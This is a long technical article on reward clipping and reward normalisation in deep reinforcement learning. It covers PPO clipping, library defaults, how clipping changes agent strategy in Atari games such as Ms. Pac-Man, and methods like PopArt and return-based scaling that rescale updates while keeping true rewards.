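
Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, clips a ratio of probabilities to prevent abrupt changes in the policy. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which used PPO to train an agent on a role-playing game, gives the quantity to maximise as the average of

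min(q·A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

Here A is the estimated advantage, and q is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The function clip keeps q between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a good action had a probability of 0.5, raising the probability above 0.6 does not increase the objective further, whether the advantage is 2 or 200. The advantages are calculated from the rewards the researcher supplies, so PPO can be used with true or clipped rewards.

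Similarly, moving the Pokémon agent's value estimate more than ε towards its target did not reduce the critic's loss any further. Unlike a ratio of probabilities, a value has the same units as the rewards. The developers of Ray, which includes the reinforcement learning library RLlib, warn that this limit is sensitive to reward scale and advise users to raise it when they expect large values. Tasks with returns of 1 and 100 would need different limits.

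### Who still clips rewards

Several software packages for Atari research still clip rewards by default. According to Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*, a fast version of the Arcade Learning Environment that runs many copies of a game in parallel limits rewards to between -1 and 1 unless the user turns this off. Stable-Baselines3 replaces each reward with its sign by default. RLlib does the same, but only for Atari games, according to Ray's *AlgorithmConfig.environment*. RLlib users can turn on the sign rule for other tasks. They can also choose their own cut-off, which would preserve differences between smaller rewards while limiting extreme ones.

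In other packages, users choose whether to clip rewards. EnvPool, another library for running environments in parallel, includes the sign rule, but it is off by default. Gymnasium, a common interface for reinforcement learning environments, has an Atari preprocessing tool that doesn't clip rewards.

| Software | Clips Atari rewards by default? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| ALE vector environment | Yes | Cut-off at -1 and 1 |
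| Stable-Baselines3 | Yes | Sign |
| RLlib | Yes | Sign |
| EnvPool | No | Sign, if switched on |
| Gymnasium's Atari preprocessing | No | None |

We can't tell from these defaults how many researchers keep them, but recent papers still use clipping. The agents in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* learned from rewards of -1, 0 and 1, and the paper reports their raw game scores, as Mnih and colleagues did in 2013. Its method also adds a bonus to the reward that depends on the average absolute clipped reward in each batch. Under the sign rule, that average is the share of steps with a nonzero reward, so the bonus adapts to how often rewards occur but not to how many points the game awards.

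Different default settings can make experiments hard to compare. A researcher who moves from Gymnasium's preprocessing tool to the ALE vector environment has to turn clipping off to get equivalent rewards, or the same algorithm will train towards a different goal. Castro notes that libraries also differ on whether losing a life ends an episode, and urges researchers to state exactly how their software turns a game into a learning problem.

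## How do agents play Ms. Pac-Man and other games with clipped and with true rewards?

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding four ghosts. Each maze also has four power pellets, each of which lets the player eat the ghosts for a few seconds. The original Atari manual, reproduced on the web page *Ms. Pac-Man*, lists 10 points for a pellet and 50 for a power pellet. Successive ghosts eaten on one power pellet are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points. Fruit appears occasionally and is worth from 100 points for a cherry to 5,000 for a banana. Clipping reduces each of these rewards to 1.

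Published accounts give different point values for Ms. Pac-Man. The 2016 study by van Hasselt and colleagues gives 25 points for a pellet and 100 or more for a ghost, although its introduction mentions a ghost worth up to 1,600. The later article by van Hasselt and Hessel gives 10 for a pellet and 200 to 1,600 for a ghost, which matches the manual.

### What a ghost is worth

Eating four ghosts on one power pellet earns 3,000 points, as much as 300 pellets, but only as much as four pellets once rewards are clipped. According to *Beat It! Ms. Pac-Man*, a player's guide, a maze holds about 150 pellets. Together with the four power pellets, these are worth 1,700 points, while the ghosts can bring up to 12,000. Excluding fruit, ghosts can therefore supply 88% of a maze's points but only 9% of its clipped rewards (16 out of 170).

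*Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (Torrey, 2020) suggests how many of these points an agent can earn. Software identified the objects on the screen for Torrey's agents, and they saw one demonstration. They received a success signal for each ghost they caught, a failure signal for running into a dangerous ghost, and nothing for pellets. On the first level they averaged about 8 catches out of a possible 16, and about 5,600 points. An earlier agent, heavily engineered to score well on that level, had averaged about 3,800. Like a clipped reward, the success signal was the same for a ghost worth 200 points and one worth 1,600, but it was given only for catching ghosts, which are worth more points than pellets.

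To see how clipping affects the choice between ghosts and pellets, suppose an agent needs 5 decisions to reach each pellet and 25 to catch each ghost. These timings are only illustrative. At 15 decisions a second, a chase takes about 1.7 seconds, enough time to eat five pellets. The table compares the two options, with and without a discount factor of 0.99.

| Choice | Ghosts, true | Pellets, true | Ghosts, clipped | Pellets, clipped |
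|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ghost or 5 pellets | 200 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| The same, discounted | 157 | 44 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Four ghosts or 20 pellets | 3,000 | 200 | 4 | 20 |
| The same, discounted | 1,373 | 124 | 2.2 | 12.4 |

The agent should chase even a single ghost under true rewards but keep eating pellets under clipped ones. Discounting more than halves the value of the four ghosts, because the most valuable one comes last, but it doesn't change either choice.

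The table counts the pellets as lost, though they stay in the maze and the agent can usually eat them later. Without discounting, a chase that only postponed them would lose no reward, and even a clipped agent would gain 1 from it. With discounting, a delay of 25 decisions reduces the value of everything that follows by 22%. An endless supply of pellets, one every 5 decisions, has a clipped value of 19.6, so the delay reduces it by 4.4, the same as giving up five pellets for good. If only two pellets remained and no new maze followed, the reduction would be about 0.4, and the clipped agent should go for the ghost first.

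When a ghost and a pellet give equal rewards, the agent should therefore take whichever is quicker and safer to reach, and eat a ghost that happens to be in its way. Clipping also makes danger matter more in this choice. Suppose a ghost and a pellet are equally close, but going for the ghost adds a 1% risk of ending the game. With the same endless supply of pellets ahead, this risk lowers the expected clipped return by about 0.2, and the ghost gives no extra reward to make up for it. In true points, the risk lowers the expected return by about 2, but the ghost is worth 190 more than the pellet.

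Under clipping, the agent still has some reason to eat power pellets, even though it no longer sees the extra 40 points, because they make the ghosts harmless for a while and let it collect more pellets.

### The comparison on 57 games

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared clipped and true rewards using Double DQN. They trained a separate network on the true rewards of each of the 57 games, using PopArt to normalise the targets. Training lasted 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. They then ran the best-performing agent in each game for 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes. For the clipped version, they used scores that Wang and colleagues had published earlier in 2016.

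In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent averaged 2,711 points and the PopArt agent 4,964. The human tester scored 6,952, and the human-normalised scores were 36% for the clipped agent and 70% for the PopArt agent. Van Hasselt and colleagues write that the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts. According to van Hasselt and Hessel, the clipped agent ate only pellets and never chased ghosts.

This matches the arithmetic above, but the evidence about behaviour consists of videos, and neither publication reports how many ghosts each agent ate. The gain of 2,252 points is less than a player can earn from one power pellet by catching all four ghosts, so the PopArt agent still missed most of the available points.

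The results in other games varied enormously. In the table below, the last column gives the change in the human-normalised score, in percentage points.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Clipped | True rewards with PopArt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 | +1,920 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 | +440 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 98 | 1,172 | +90 |
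| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 | +34 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 | +25 |
| Pong | -20.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 | -1 |
| Skiing | -17,098 | -4,337 | -9,022 | -13,585 | -36 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 | -209 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 | -621 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 | -17,977 |

The PopArt agents matched or beat the clipped ones in 32 of the 57 games. Van Hasselt and colleagues report a median difference of +0.4% and a mean difference of +34%, and conclude that PopArt can replace clipping without lowering overall performance.

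The small median means that gains and losses were about equally common, not that scores stayed much the same. The game in the middle of the ranking is Pitfall, which neither agent had learned to play. The score there went from -29.9 to -2.6, while the human tester reached 6,464.

The mean is less reliable still. The published raw scores reproduce the count of 32 games and the median, but by the paper's own formula they give a mean of about -256%. The discrepancy comes from Video Pinball, where the human tester beat random play by only 1,411 points. Dividing the PopArt agent's loss of 253,655 points by that gap gives -17,977%, which outweighs the gains in all the other games combined. If random play in Video Pinball counts as 0 points instead of 16,257, the mean is +34%, so the published mean may be based on a different reference score for this game. Without Video Pinball, the mean over the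 other 56 games is about +60%. Because a single game can decide whether true rewards appear to help on average, the results for individual games are more informative.

### Where the agents with true rewards did worse

In Star Gunner, the PopArt agent scored 589 points, fewer than random play. It also scored below random play in Wizard of Wor, where the score fell from 7,492 to 483, and in Chopper Command, where it fell from 5,809 to 775. These agents probably failed to learn. A change of goal is unlikely to explain scores this low, because even an agent that pursues the true points short-sightedly should beat random play.

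For Time Pilot, by contrast, van Hasselt and colleagues describe two distinct ways of playing. The player flies a plane and shoots at enemies, including a mothership whose destruction leads to the next level. The PopArt agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earned it many points. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. This strategy looks less skilful, but it was safer and earned 8,339 points over a whole game, compared with 4,870 for the PopArt agent.

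Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor. At 0.99, points that arrive 30 seconds later count for about 1% of their value. If rushing to the next level brings many points now but ends the game half a minute sooner, the points the agent loses barely count against those it gains. Clipping removes this incentive by making the mothership worth no more than any other target. Because the researchers judged the agents on the undiscounted score, the distortion from clipping partly offset the one from discounting.

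Like van Hasselt and colleagues, *Return-based Scaling* (2021), which proposes another way to normalise learning updates, also says that counting rewards suits many Atari games. That may be why the clipped agents did so well in some of them. But both agents scored far below the maximum in Video Pinball. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) puts that maximum at 89 million, compared with 10 in Surround.

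*Return-based Scaling* also names Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping makes impossible to solve. The 2016 scores support this only for Bowling, where the agent with true rewards did better than the clipped agent but still fell well short of the human tester. In Skiing, the agent with true rewards did worse, though clipping may still rule out the best play. Both agents scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, because true rewards don't help an agent that hardly ever finds one.

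### How much of the difference is due to clipping?

The comparison can't isolate the effect of reward clipping, because the two versions of Double DQN differed in several ways. The PopArt version clipped neither rewards nor errors, normalised its targets, and used a roughly tuned step size of 0.0001. The scores for the clipped version came from another paper's training runs. The published table has only one score for each version of each game and doesn't show how much scores would vary across repeated runs.

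Van Hasselt and colleagues do not report scores for an agent with PopArt and clipped rewards, which would have shown what normalisation does on its own, or for an agent with true rewards and no PopArt, which would have shown the effect of removing only the clipping. They did run the second agent, and had predicted that it would perform worse, but they report only the sizes of its gradients. Its scores would have been hard to interpret anyway, because they found no step size that suited all the games.

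Pong is a limited control for the other differences between the versions. Clipping leaves its rewards unchanged, and both agents scored nearly the same, but their scores were close to the maximum of 21, so those differences had little room to affect the scores.

The true rewards explain the ghost hunting more clearly than they explain the higher scores. PopArt applies the same shift and scale to every target in a game, so if the rewards had stayed clipped, a ghost would still have been worth the same as a pellet after normalisation, and the agent would have had no new reason to chase it. The true rewards gave it that reason, and PopArt presumably made it possible to learn from them. It is unknown how many of the 2,252 extra points came from the hunting and how many from better learning in general. The gains were much larger in Gopher and Centipede, but van Hasselt and colleagues don't describe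 any change in behaviour there, so those gains could have come from the true rewards or from better learning in general.

A second comparison in Ms. Pac-Man has a similar weakness. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (de la Cruz, Du and Taylor, 2019) used A3C, an actor-critic method in which several copies of the agent play in parallel. One version learned from clipped rewards. Another learned from the true rewards and kept its value estimates small with value compression, a method from Pohlen and colleagues. De la Cruz's group had already applied value compression to A3C in *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The 2019 paper also tested each version with self-imitation, which gives the agent extra training on past moments when the return was higher than its estimate.

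The agent with both true rewards and self-imitation had the highest average score over three runs. De la Cruz and colleagues concluded that telling large rewards from small ones matters in Ms. Pac-Man, and that self-imitation helps the agent repeat experiences with large returns. The two changes plausibly reinforce each other, because true rewards lead the agent to imitate catching a ghost, while clipped rewards favor moments with many rewards, such as a clear run through a row of pellets. But here too they removed clipping and changed how the network represents values at the same time, so the gain can't be credited to the rewards alone.

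Their best agents reached about 8,000 points, compared with 4,964 for the PopArt agent. Part of this advantage came from first training on eight games by human players, the best of which scored 18,241.

### Looking inside a trained agent

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, examined what a DQN trained on clipped rewards had learned. They recorded 120,000 game states together with the network's value estimates and the activity of its last hidden layer. They mapped the states so that those the network represented similarly lay close together, then looked at what the states in each cluster had in common.

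One of the games Zahavy and colleagues studied was Pacman, a simpler relative of Ms. Pac-Man with two ghosts. They report that eating a brick, the equivalent of a pellet, earns 1 point. Four bonus bricks in the corners earn 5 points each and make the ghosts vulnerable. A bonus box worth 100 points occasionally appears for a short time. The agent had learned to visit the four bonus bricks in a fixed order. But states in which the bonus box was visible formed a separate cluster, and the network gave them a lower value. They regard this lower value as a clear effect of reward clipping.

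Clipping explains why the box didn't raise the value estimate by much, since it was worth no more to the agent than a single brick. But it doesn't explain why the estimate fell, because even a reward of 1 should raise it slightly, or leave it unchanged if the agent never fetches the box. Something else must have differed between these states and the others. The clusters also differed in the number of remaining bricks, so the box may have appeared when fewer were left. Zahavy and colleagues didn't train an agent on the true rewards, which would have shown whether the box then raised the estimate. The visits to the bonus bricks fit the earlier point about power pellets. With clipped rewards, a bonus brick is worth no more than any other, but it protects the agent from the ghosts.

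In the same study, Zahavy and colleagues attributed only part of the agent's trouble in Seaquest, a submarine game, to clipping. At first, the player earns 20 points for each enemy and 50 for each rescued diver. Collecting the full reward requires surfacing with six divers, which also raises the value of later enemies and divers. The agent shot enemies, never collected more than two divers, and sometimes shot at a diver as if it were an enemy. It scored about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts. They note that clipping shrinks the bonus for six divers, but also that shooting earns points immediately, while rescuing divers earns them only after a long sequence of actions.

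The 2016 scores suggest that the delay was the bigger obstacle. With true rewards and PopArt, the score in Seaquest fell from 16,453 to 10,932, while the human tester scored 42,055. An agent that almost never brings six divers to the surface rarely receives the bonus, however large it is.

### Letting the agent use both kinds of reward

Clipping helps in some games and hurts in others, so an agent can be trained on both clipped and true rewards. The agent in *Return-based Scaling* had ten value outputs, half of which learned from clipped rewards. It could follow the clipped outputs whenever that brought a higher true score. Such an agent could shoot at everything that moves in a game like Time Pilot and still hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man.

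When the researchers compared methods for handling reward scale in this agent, clipping produced a significantly higher mean score than the alternatives. They caution that the comparison isn't direct, because half the agent's outputs already used clipped rewards. The result still fits *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, which describes clipping as often acceptable for learning robust behaviour but different from optimising the game's score. An agent with both kinds of output treats maximising the number of rewards as one possible strategy and uses the true score to decide when to follow it.

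## How can updates be rescaled while the true rewards are kept?

The simplest way to keep the true rewards but avoid oversized updates is to divide each task's rewards by a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged. This is sometimes enough. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that for robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, a constant worked as well as a scale the program kept recalculating. In three of the tasks, scaling the rewards more than doubled what the PPO agents earned.

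A constant works less well when returns grow a lot during training. If a researcher picks a constant that suits random play in Ms. Pac-Man and the discounted returns then grow fiftyfold, updates to the lower layers could become 2,500 (50²) times as large. A constant that suits expert play would make the first updates far too small, and the researcher would have to know in advance how well the agent would play.

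### PopArt step by step

PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, estimates the scale from the targets as they arrive. For each new target Y, computed from the true rewards, it updates three numbers:

μ ← (1 − β)·μ + β·Y

ν ← (1 − β)·ν + β·Y²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

Here μ is the running mean of the targets, ν is the running mean of their squares (the second moment), and σ is their standard deviation. The step size β, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly these statistics adjust to new targets.

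The network has a normalised output n(s), which learning moves towards (Y − μ)/σ instead of Y. To recover a value in game points, the agent reverses the calculation:

v(s) = σ·n(s) + μ

The agent uses these recovered values when it computes later targets, so the targets stay in game points too.

Suppose the last layer has one weight, w = 2, and a bias, b = 1, and the statistics are μ = 0 and σ = 1. In some state, the layer below supplies a feature of 3, so the output is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. With these statistics, the value is also 7. Then a target of 25 arrives for this state. With β = 0.2, μ rises to 5 and σ to about 10, so the normalised target is about (25 − 5) / 10 = 2.

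If only the statistics changed, one surprising target would spoil the estimates the network has already learned for every state. The output for this state would still be 7, but the recovered value would become 10 × 7 + 5 = 75. The value of a state with a feature of 1 would jump from 3 to 35, although the agent has learned nothing new about it.

PopArt prevents this by changing the last layer at the same moment. If the new statistics are μ′ and σ′, the new weight and bias are

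w′ = (σ/σ′)·w

b′ = (σ·b + μ − μ′)/σ′

In the example, w′ = 0.2 and b′ = (1 + 0 − 5) / 10 = −0.4. The output becomes 0.2 × 3 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the value is 10 × 0.2 + 5 = 7, as before. The other state also keeps its value of 3. The correction is exact for every state because σ′·(w′·h + b′) + μ′ simplifies to σ·(w·h + b) + μ for any feature h. The correction requires a linear last layer, which most value networks already have.

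Only then does the agent take an ordinary learning step, from an output of 0.2 towards a target of 2.

### A limit on surprises

However large a target is, its normalised version can't exceed a limit that depends only on β:

−√((1 − β)/β) ≤ (Y − μ)/σ ≤ √((1 − β)/β)

The normalised target is largest when a long run of identical targets is followed by a different one. If the new target differs from the others by d, the mean moves β·d towards it, leaving a distance of (1 − β)·d. The updated spread, σ, is √(β(1 − β))·d. Dividing the distance by σ cancels d and gives the limit, √((1 − β)/β). If the earlier targets already varied, σ is larger and the normalised target is smaller.

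With β = 0.0001, the limit on normalised targets is about 100. With β = 0.2, it is 2, and the target of 25 in the example almost reached this limit after normalisation. A researcher can therefore set the limit before training without knowing the task's rewards.

The limit holds only if the program updates the statistics before the network learns from the new target. In Hessel and colleagues' multi-task agent, the network learned first, so the first large return in a game was still divided by the old σ. They mention the safer order but say they didn't need it.

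### What happens in the lower layers

Without PopArt, the error in the example would be 25 − 7 = 18, and the update to the layer below would be proportional to the error times the output weight, 18 × 2 = 36. With PopArt, the error is 1.8 and the weight is 0.2, so the product is 0.36. The update is smaller by a factor of σ² = 100.

The last layer still learns just as fast as before. With a step size of 0.01, one step on the weight and bias raises the value from 7 to 8.8 in both cases. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that, under plain gradient descent, PopArt gives exactly the same predictions as an unnormalised network in which the updates to all layers below the last are divided by σ². PopArt therefore removes the quadratic growth from the lower layers but lets the last layer adapt to the size of the targets.

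Adam and RMSprop, by contrast, also rescale the steps of the last layer. PopArt can be combined with either.

### The rare target of 65,535

The experiment with binary numbers shows why the correction to the last layer matters. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network (three hidden layers of ten units) on 5,000 examples and repeated this 50 times. They searched for the best step sizes for each of three methods.

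| Method | Best step size for the network | Best β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | about 0.0003 | none | Hardly any progress between the rare large targets |
| Rescaling without the correction | about 0.003 | 0.0001 | Faster learning, but high errors after each large target |
| PopArt | about 0.003 | about 0.3 | Much lower errors than either |

Both forms of rescaling allowed a network step size ten times as large as plain gradient descent. But without the correction, the statistics had to change slowly. At a β of 0.3, one target of 65,535 would move μ from around 500 to around 20,000, which would also shift every prediction for the ordinary numbers. PopArt could use this fast setting because its correction kept predictions unchanged when the statistics changed. No normalised target can exceed about 1.5 at that setting, whereas the limit at a β of 0.0001 is 100, so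 large targets could still cause large updates at the slower setting.

### One policy, many sets of statistics

A single μ and σ can't balance several tasks. If two equally common tasks have returns centred on zero with spreads of 1 and 100, their combined spread is about 71. Dividing all returns by 71 still leaves one task's spread 100 times as large as the other's.

Hessel and colleagues therefore gave each of the 57 Atari games its own μ, σ and value output. When a stretch of play arrives from game i, the program normalises the returns with μᵢ and σᵢ and trains only the value output for that game. The correction to the last layer likewise changes only that output's weights and bias. All the games share the layers below and a single policy, whose update is proportional to

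((G − μᵢ)/σᵢ − nᵢ(s)) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Since the value estimate is σᵢ·nᵢ(s) + μᵢ, the first factor equals (G − vᵢ(s))/σᵢ. The mean cancels, leaving the ordinary advantage divided by the game's spread. In the earlier example with two actions, an advantage of 200 raised an action's probability from 50% to 88% in one step. If that task's σ is 100, the normalised advantage is 2 and the probability rises to 50.5%, as it did in the task with small rewards.

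The program needs a record of which game each stretch of play came from, but only during training, because the agent doesn't use the value estimates to choose actions.

### What stays the same and what changes

PopArt doesn't change the best policy for a task. Within one task, it divides every advantage by the same positive number, so if the true rewards are 200 for a ghost and 10 for a pellet, the ghost is still worth 20 times as much. In Q-learning, all actions share the same σ and μ, so the action with the highest normalised output also has the highest value.

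One exception is an agent that gets a bonus for keeping its policy random, a common way to encourage exploration. The agent weighs this bonus against the advantages, so dividing the advantages by σ changes how random the final policy is. The division also makes a single bonus setting suit more tasks.

PopArt does change the priorities between tasks. If σ stayed fixed, the shared policy would be trained to maximise the sum of each task's return divided by its spread. An improvement of one standard deviation would then count equally in Pong and in Crazy Climber, which can change how the network compromises between tasks. During training, as the agent improves at a game and its returns spread out, each point in that game also counts for less. This counteracts the feedback loop in which the best-learned game keeps gaining influence.

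PopArt balances reward scales between tasks, but not within a task. If the later levels of a game give 100 times as much reward as the early ones, PopArt normalizes both with the same σ, so the imbalance between the levels remains.

### Small spreads and slow statistics

PopArt can amplify noise in tasks with very sparse rewards. Before an agent finds any reward, its targets come from its own value estimates, which vary slightly between states by chance. If these differences have a spread of 0.01, PopArt magnifies them 100 times, and the shared layers receive noise as strong as the signals from other games. Hessel and colleagues keep σ from falling below 0.0001, which prevents division by zero but still allows noise to grow 10,000-fold. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest starting with a very large ν, such as 10,000 or a million, so that small early targets adjust the statistics while barely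 changing the network.

In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul and colleagues show the danger of dividing each error by the recent size of the errors. They trained a simple model to output zero for any random input. Learning sped up at first, but as the errors shrank, the division magnified what was left until the error suddenly jumped a thousandfold, and the cycle repeated indefinitely. PopArt, which they regard as similar, is only partly so because it divides by the spread of the *targets*. That spread stays large in any task where some states are worth much more than others, however accurate the network becomes.

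A floor under σ can also be too high. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested an actor-critic agent with PopArt on a small game called Catch, with the rewards multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. Over 12 runs at each scale, the agent scored 0.97 with the original rewards, 0.996 with the largest and only 0.005 with the smallest. In principle, PopArt should cancel any such multiplier. A floor well above 0.001 could have caused the failure, and so could a σ that started at 1 and fell too slowly, but the scores don't show which.

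The choice of β involves a similar compromise. Hessel and colleagues set it to 0.0003 and updated the statistics once every 100 steps of play. After a sudden improvement in a game, the running mean would take about 231,000 steps of that game to move halfway to its new level. In the meantime, σ is too small, so the updates are too large.

Statistics that update faster react more to outliers. In Asterix, the score counter has six digits and resets at a million, so the agent receives a reward of -1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues found that an agent with PopArt repeatedly collapsed in this game, which they attribute to how quickly the scale changed. Their settings may have contributed, because they capped σ at 1,000. Their β of 0.001 should limit normalised targets to about 32, but with the cap, a target of -1,000,000 would still be about -1,000 after normalisation.

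*K-Score* (Xia and Li, 2025) addresses the lag with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter gives new returns more weight when its estimate of the mean is uncertain. Agents learned faster with it than with ordinary running statistics in CartPole and LunarLander, two small control tasks. But the filter divides returns by the uncertainty of the mean, not by their spread. In the version with fixed noise settings, that uncertainty doesn't depend on the returns, so multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies the normalised returns by 100. Such a filter can steady learning on one task, but it wouldn't balance tasks with different reward scales.

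### Dividing the errors

Schaul and colleagues propose a simpler alternative to PopArt. Their method, return-based scaling, leaves the targets alone and divides each error by

σ = √(Var[R] + Var[γ]·E[G²])

Here Var[R] is the variance of single rewards, and E[G²] is the average squared return. The discount factor γ varies because the method sets it to 0 at the last step of an episode, after which there are no more rewards. For a γ close to 1, Var[γ] is roughly 1 divided by the length of an episode. The formula approximates the typical error early in learning. The first term covers the error in predicting individual rewards, and the second covers the error when an episode ends and the expected future rewards disappear.

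Simpler formulas for the scale leave out relevant information. The standard deviation of the rewards is zero in a task that gives a reward of 1 at every step, even though the returns approach 100. The standard deviation of the returns doesn't depend on their order, so it can be the same for a value that rises smoothly as for one that jumps around and is harder to learn.

The combined formula also adjusts for how often rewards arrive. In the earlier example, rewards of 1 arrive on half of all steps in one task and on one step in a hundred in the other. With a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, σ is about 1.5 in the first task and 0.1 in the second, so errors in the second task receive about 14 times as much weight.

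The method computes these statistics from everything the agent has seen, so there is no β to tune and a single outlier has less effect. But old experience still counts after the agent has improved. To guard against the first large reward, the method also calculates σ from the current batch and uses the larger of the two values. It never lets σ fall below the noise level of the untrained network, which is typically about 0.01.

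Schaul and colleagues tested the method on the 57 Atari games, with one run per game. It made no meaningful difference for an agent with a single value output, which they attribute mainly to the Adam optimizer. Without scaling, their agent with ten value outputs, which also covered five discount factors, did little better than the single-output agent. With scaling, it improved greatly. PopArt with separate statistics for each output came close on most measures but had a far lower median score. All ten outputs learned the same game, so the experiment tests the balance between goals that share a network, but not between different games.

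Return-based scaling has no term like μ, which matters when all the values are far from zero. In Skiing, the agent receives large negative rewards at each step, and its average value estimate could take 500 million frames to become accurate. When Schaul and colleagues set the output's initial bias to match the game's typical returns, the agent learned much faster and passed human level in under two billion frames.

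### Dividing the rewards

PPO programs often rescale the rewards themselves, usually by the procedure described in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). After each reward r, the program updates a running sum, R ← γ·R + r, and divides r by the standard deviation of all values of R so far. R adds up past rewards rather than future ones, but its standard deviation still gives a rough idea of the return scale.

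Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation takes only a few lines of code and requires no changes to the network. But unlike PopArt, it doesn't preserve earlier predictions. If the standard deviation rises from 1 to 10, a correct value estimate of 7 should become 0.7, but the network keeps predicting 7 until it has relearned that state's value. The problem fades as the standard deviation stabilizes with more data.

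The table applies each method to the earlier example in which tasks A and B have returns of 1 and 100 and both estimates are 10% too low. It assumes plain gradient descent, separate output weights, and a σ of 1 for task A and 100 for task B.

| Method | Shared-layer update, task A | Shared-layer update, task B |
|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 0.09 | 900 |
| Errors divided by σ | 0.09 | 9 |
| PopArt | 0.09 | 0.09 |
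| Rewards divided by σ | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Dividing the errors leaves a factor of 100 because task B's output weight is still 90 instead of 0.9.

Whichever method the program uses, it needs separate statistics for each task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists normalising the advantages within each batch as another common step in PPO code. If a batch mixes the two tasks, this step divides all their advantages by the same number, so the imbalance remains unchanged.

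Newer agents still divide rewards by running statistics, often with a safeguard against extreme returns. SimbaV2, the agent in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), used one set of settings for 57 simulated control tasks. It divides rewards by the running spread of the returns, or by a larger number if the largest return so far would otherwise fall outside the range its value network can represent.

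SimbaV2 doesn't subtract the mean reward, because that can change the best policy when the agent influences how long an episode lasts. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 for every step it survives, and the program subtracts an average of 1. Each step now gives a reward of −0.5, so the agent does best by ending the episode quickly. PopArt avoids this problem because it subtracts μ from the finished target and adds it back when it recovers the value.

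Nauman and colleagues divide each task's rewards by the largest return the agent has achieved in that task so far. The divisor grows as the agent improves, but a single lucky episode permanently shrinks the task's later rewards. They also give the network a learned list of numbers that identifies the task, instead of a separate value output for each task. On the nine humanoid tasks, this worked better than separate outputs at every network size they tried, though the network needs the task's label as an input. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, by Liu and colleagues, uses no reward normalisation and relies on categorical predictions instead.

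## Does clipping balance the tasks of a single agent, and what does normalising each task add?

Clipping limits the size of individual rewards, but a shared agent's updates depend on returns, which also reflect how often rewards arrive and how well the agent plays. To measure how much imbalance remains after clipping, Hessel and colleagues trained IMPALA on all 57 Atari games at once, with clipped and with unclipped rewards, each with and without PopArt. The PopArt agents tracked the mean and spread of returns separately for each game and had a separate value output for each.

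### Four versions of one agent

Each agent learned from about 11.4 billion frames, or 200 million per game, which is as much play as 57 separate DQN agents would get. The paper's list of settings has stretches of 20 steps for Atari, but its main text has 100. With 20 steps, PopArt's running mean would adapt five times as fast as calculated earlier, moving halfway to a new level in about 46,000 steps of a game.

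Hessel and colleagues tuned the agents with population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent in parallel and periodically gives weaker copies the weights and settings of stronger ones, with small random changes. Each Atari population had 24 copies. The figure of 11.4 billion frames is for one copy, so each population processed about 274 billion.

The tuning covered learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.005, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain a poor result. It ranked the copies by their mean human-normalised score, with each game capped at 100%. Raising the score on one game from 100% to 1,000% didn't improve a copy's rank, so the selection already favoured balanced agents.

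After training, Hessel and colleagues tested each fixed policy for 200 episodes per game. With random starts, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps before it begins to play. With human starts, it takes over at some point in a human player's game. The table gives the median human-normalised scores.

| Training rewards | PopArt | Random starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | No | 59.7% | 28.5% |
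| Clipped | Yes | 110.7% | 101.5% |
| True | No | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| True | Yes | 107.0% | 93.7% |

Without PopArt, the agent nearly failed unless its rewards were clipped, but with PopArt, clipping raised the random-start median by only 3.7 percentage points. Clipping therefore seems to have helped this agent mainly by making the updates more even. If counting rewards were a much better goal for Atari than maximising points, the clipped agent should have kept a clear lead once PopArt rescaled both agents' updates.

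PopArt also raised the clipped agent's median by 51 points, even though none of that agent's rewards exceeded 1, so clipping had evidently left a good deal of imbalance. Suppose an agent earns one clipped reward every 200 steps as a beginner and one every 5 steps as an expert. With a discount factor of 0.99, its average return rises from 0.5 to 20. A game the agent has mastered can therefore have returns 40 times as large as those of a game it has barely begun to learn.

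PopArt may also make each game easier to learn on its own, whatever the other games do, and this could account for part of the 51 points. Separate clipped agents for each game, with and without PopArt, would have measured that effect, but the experiment didn't include them.

The agent with clipping alone lost more than half its median score when it started from positions taken from human play, while the two PopArt agents lost 9 and 13 points. The clipping-only agent may have depended more on situations that its own play usually led to.

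### Separate outputs without normalisation

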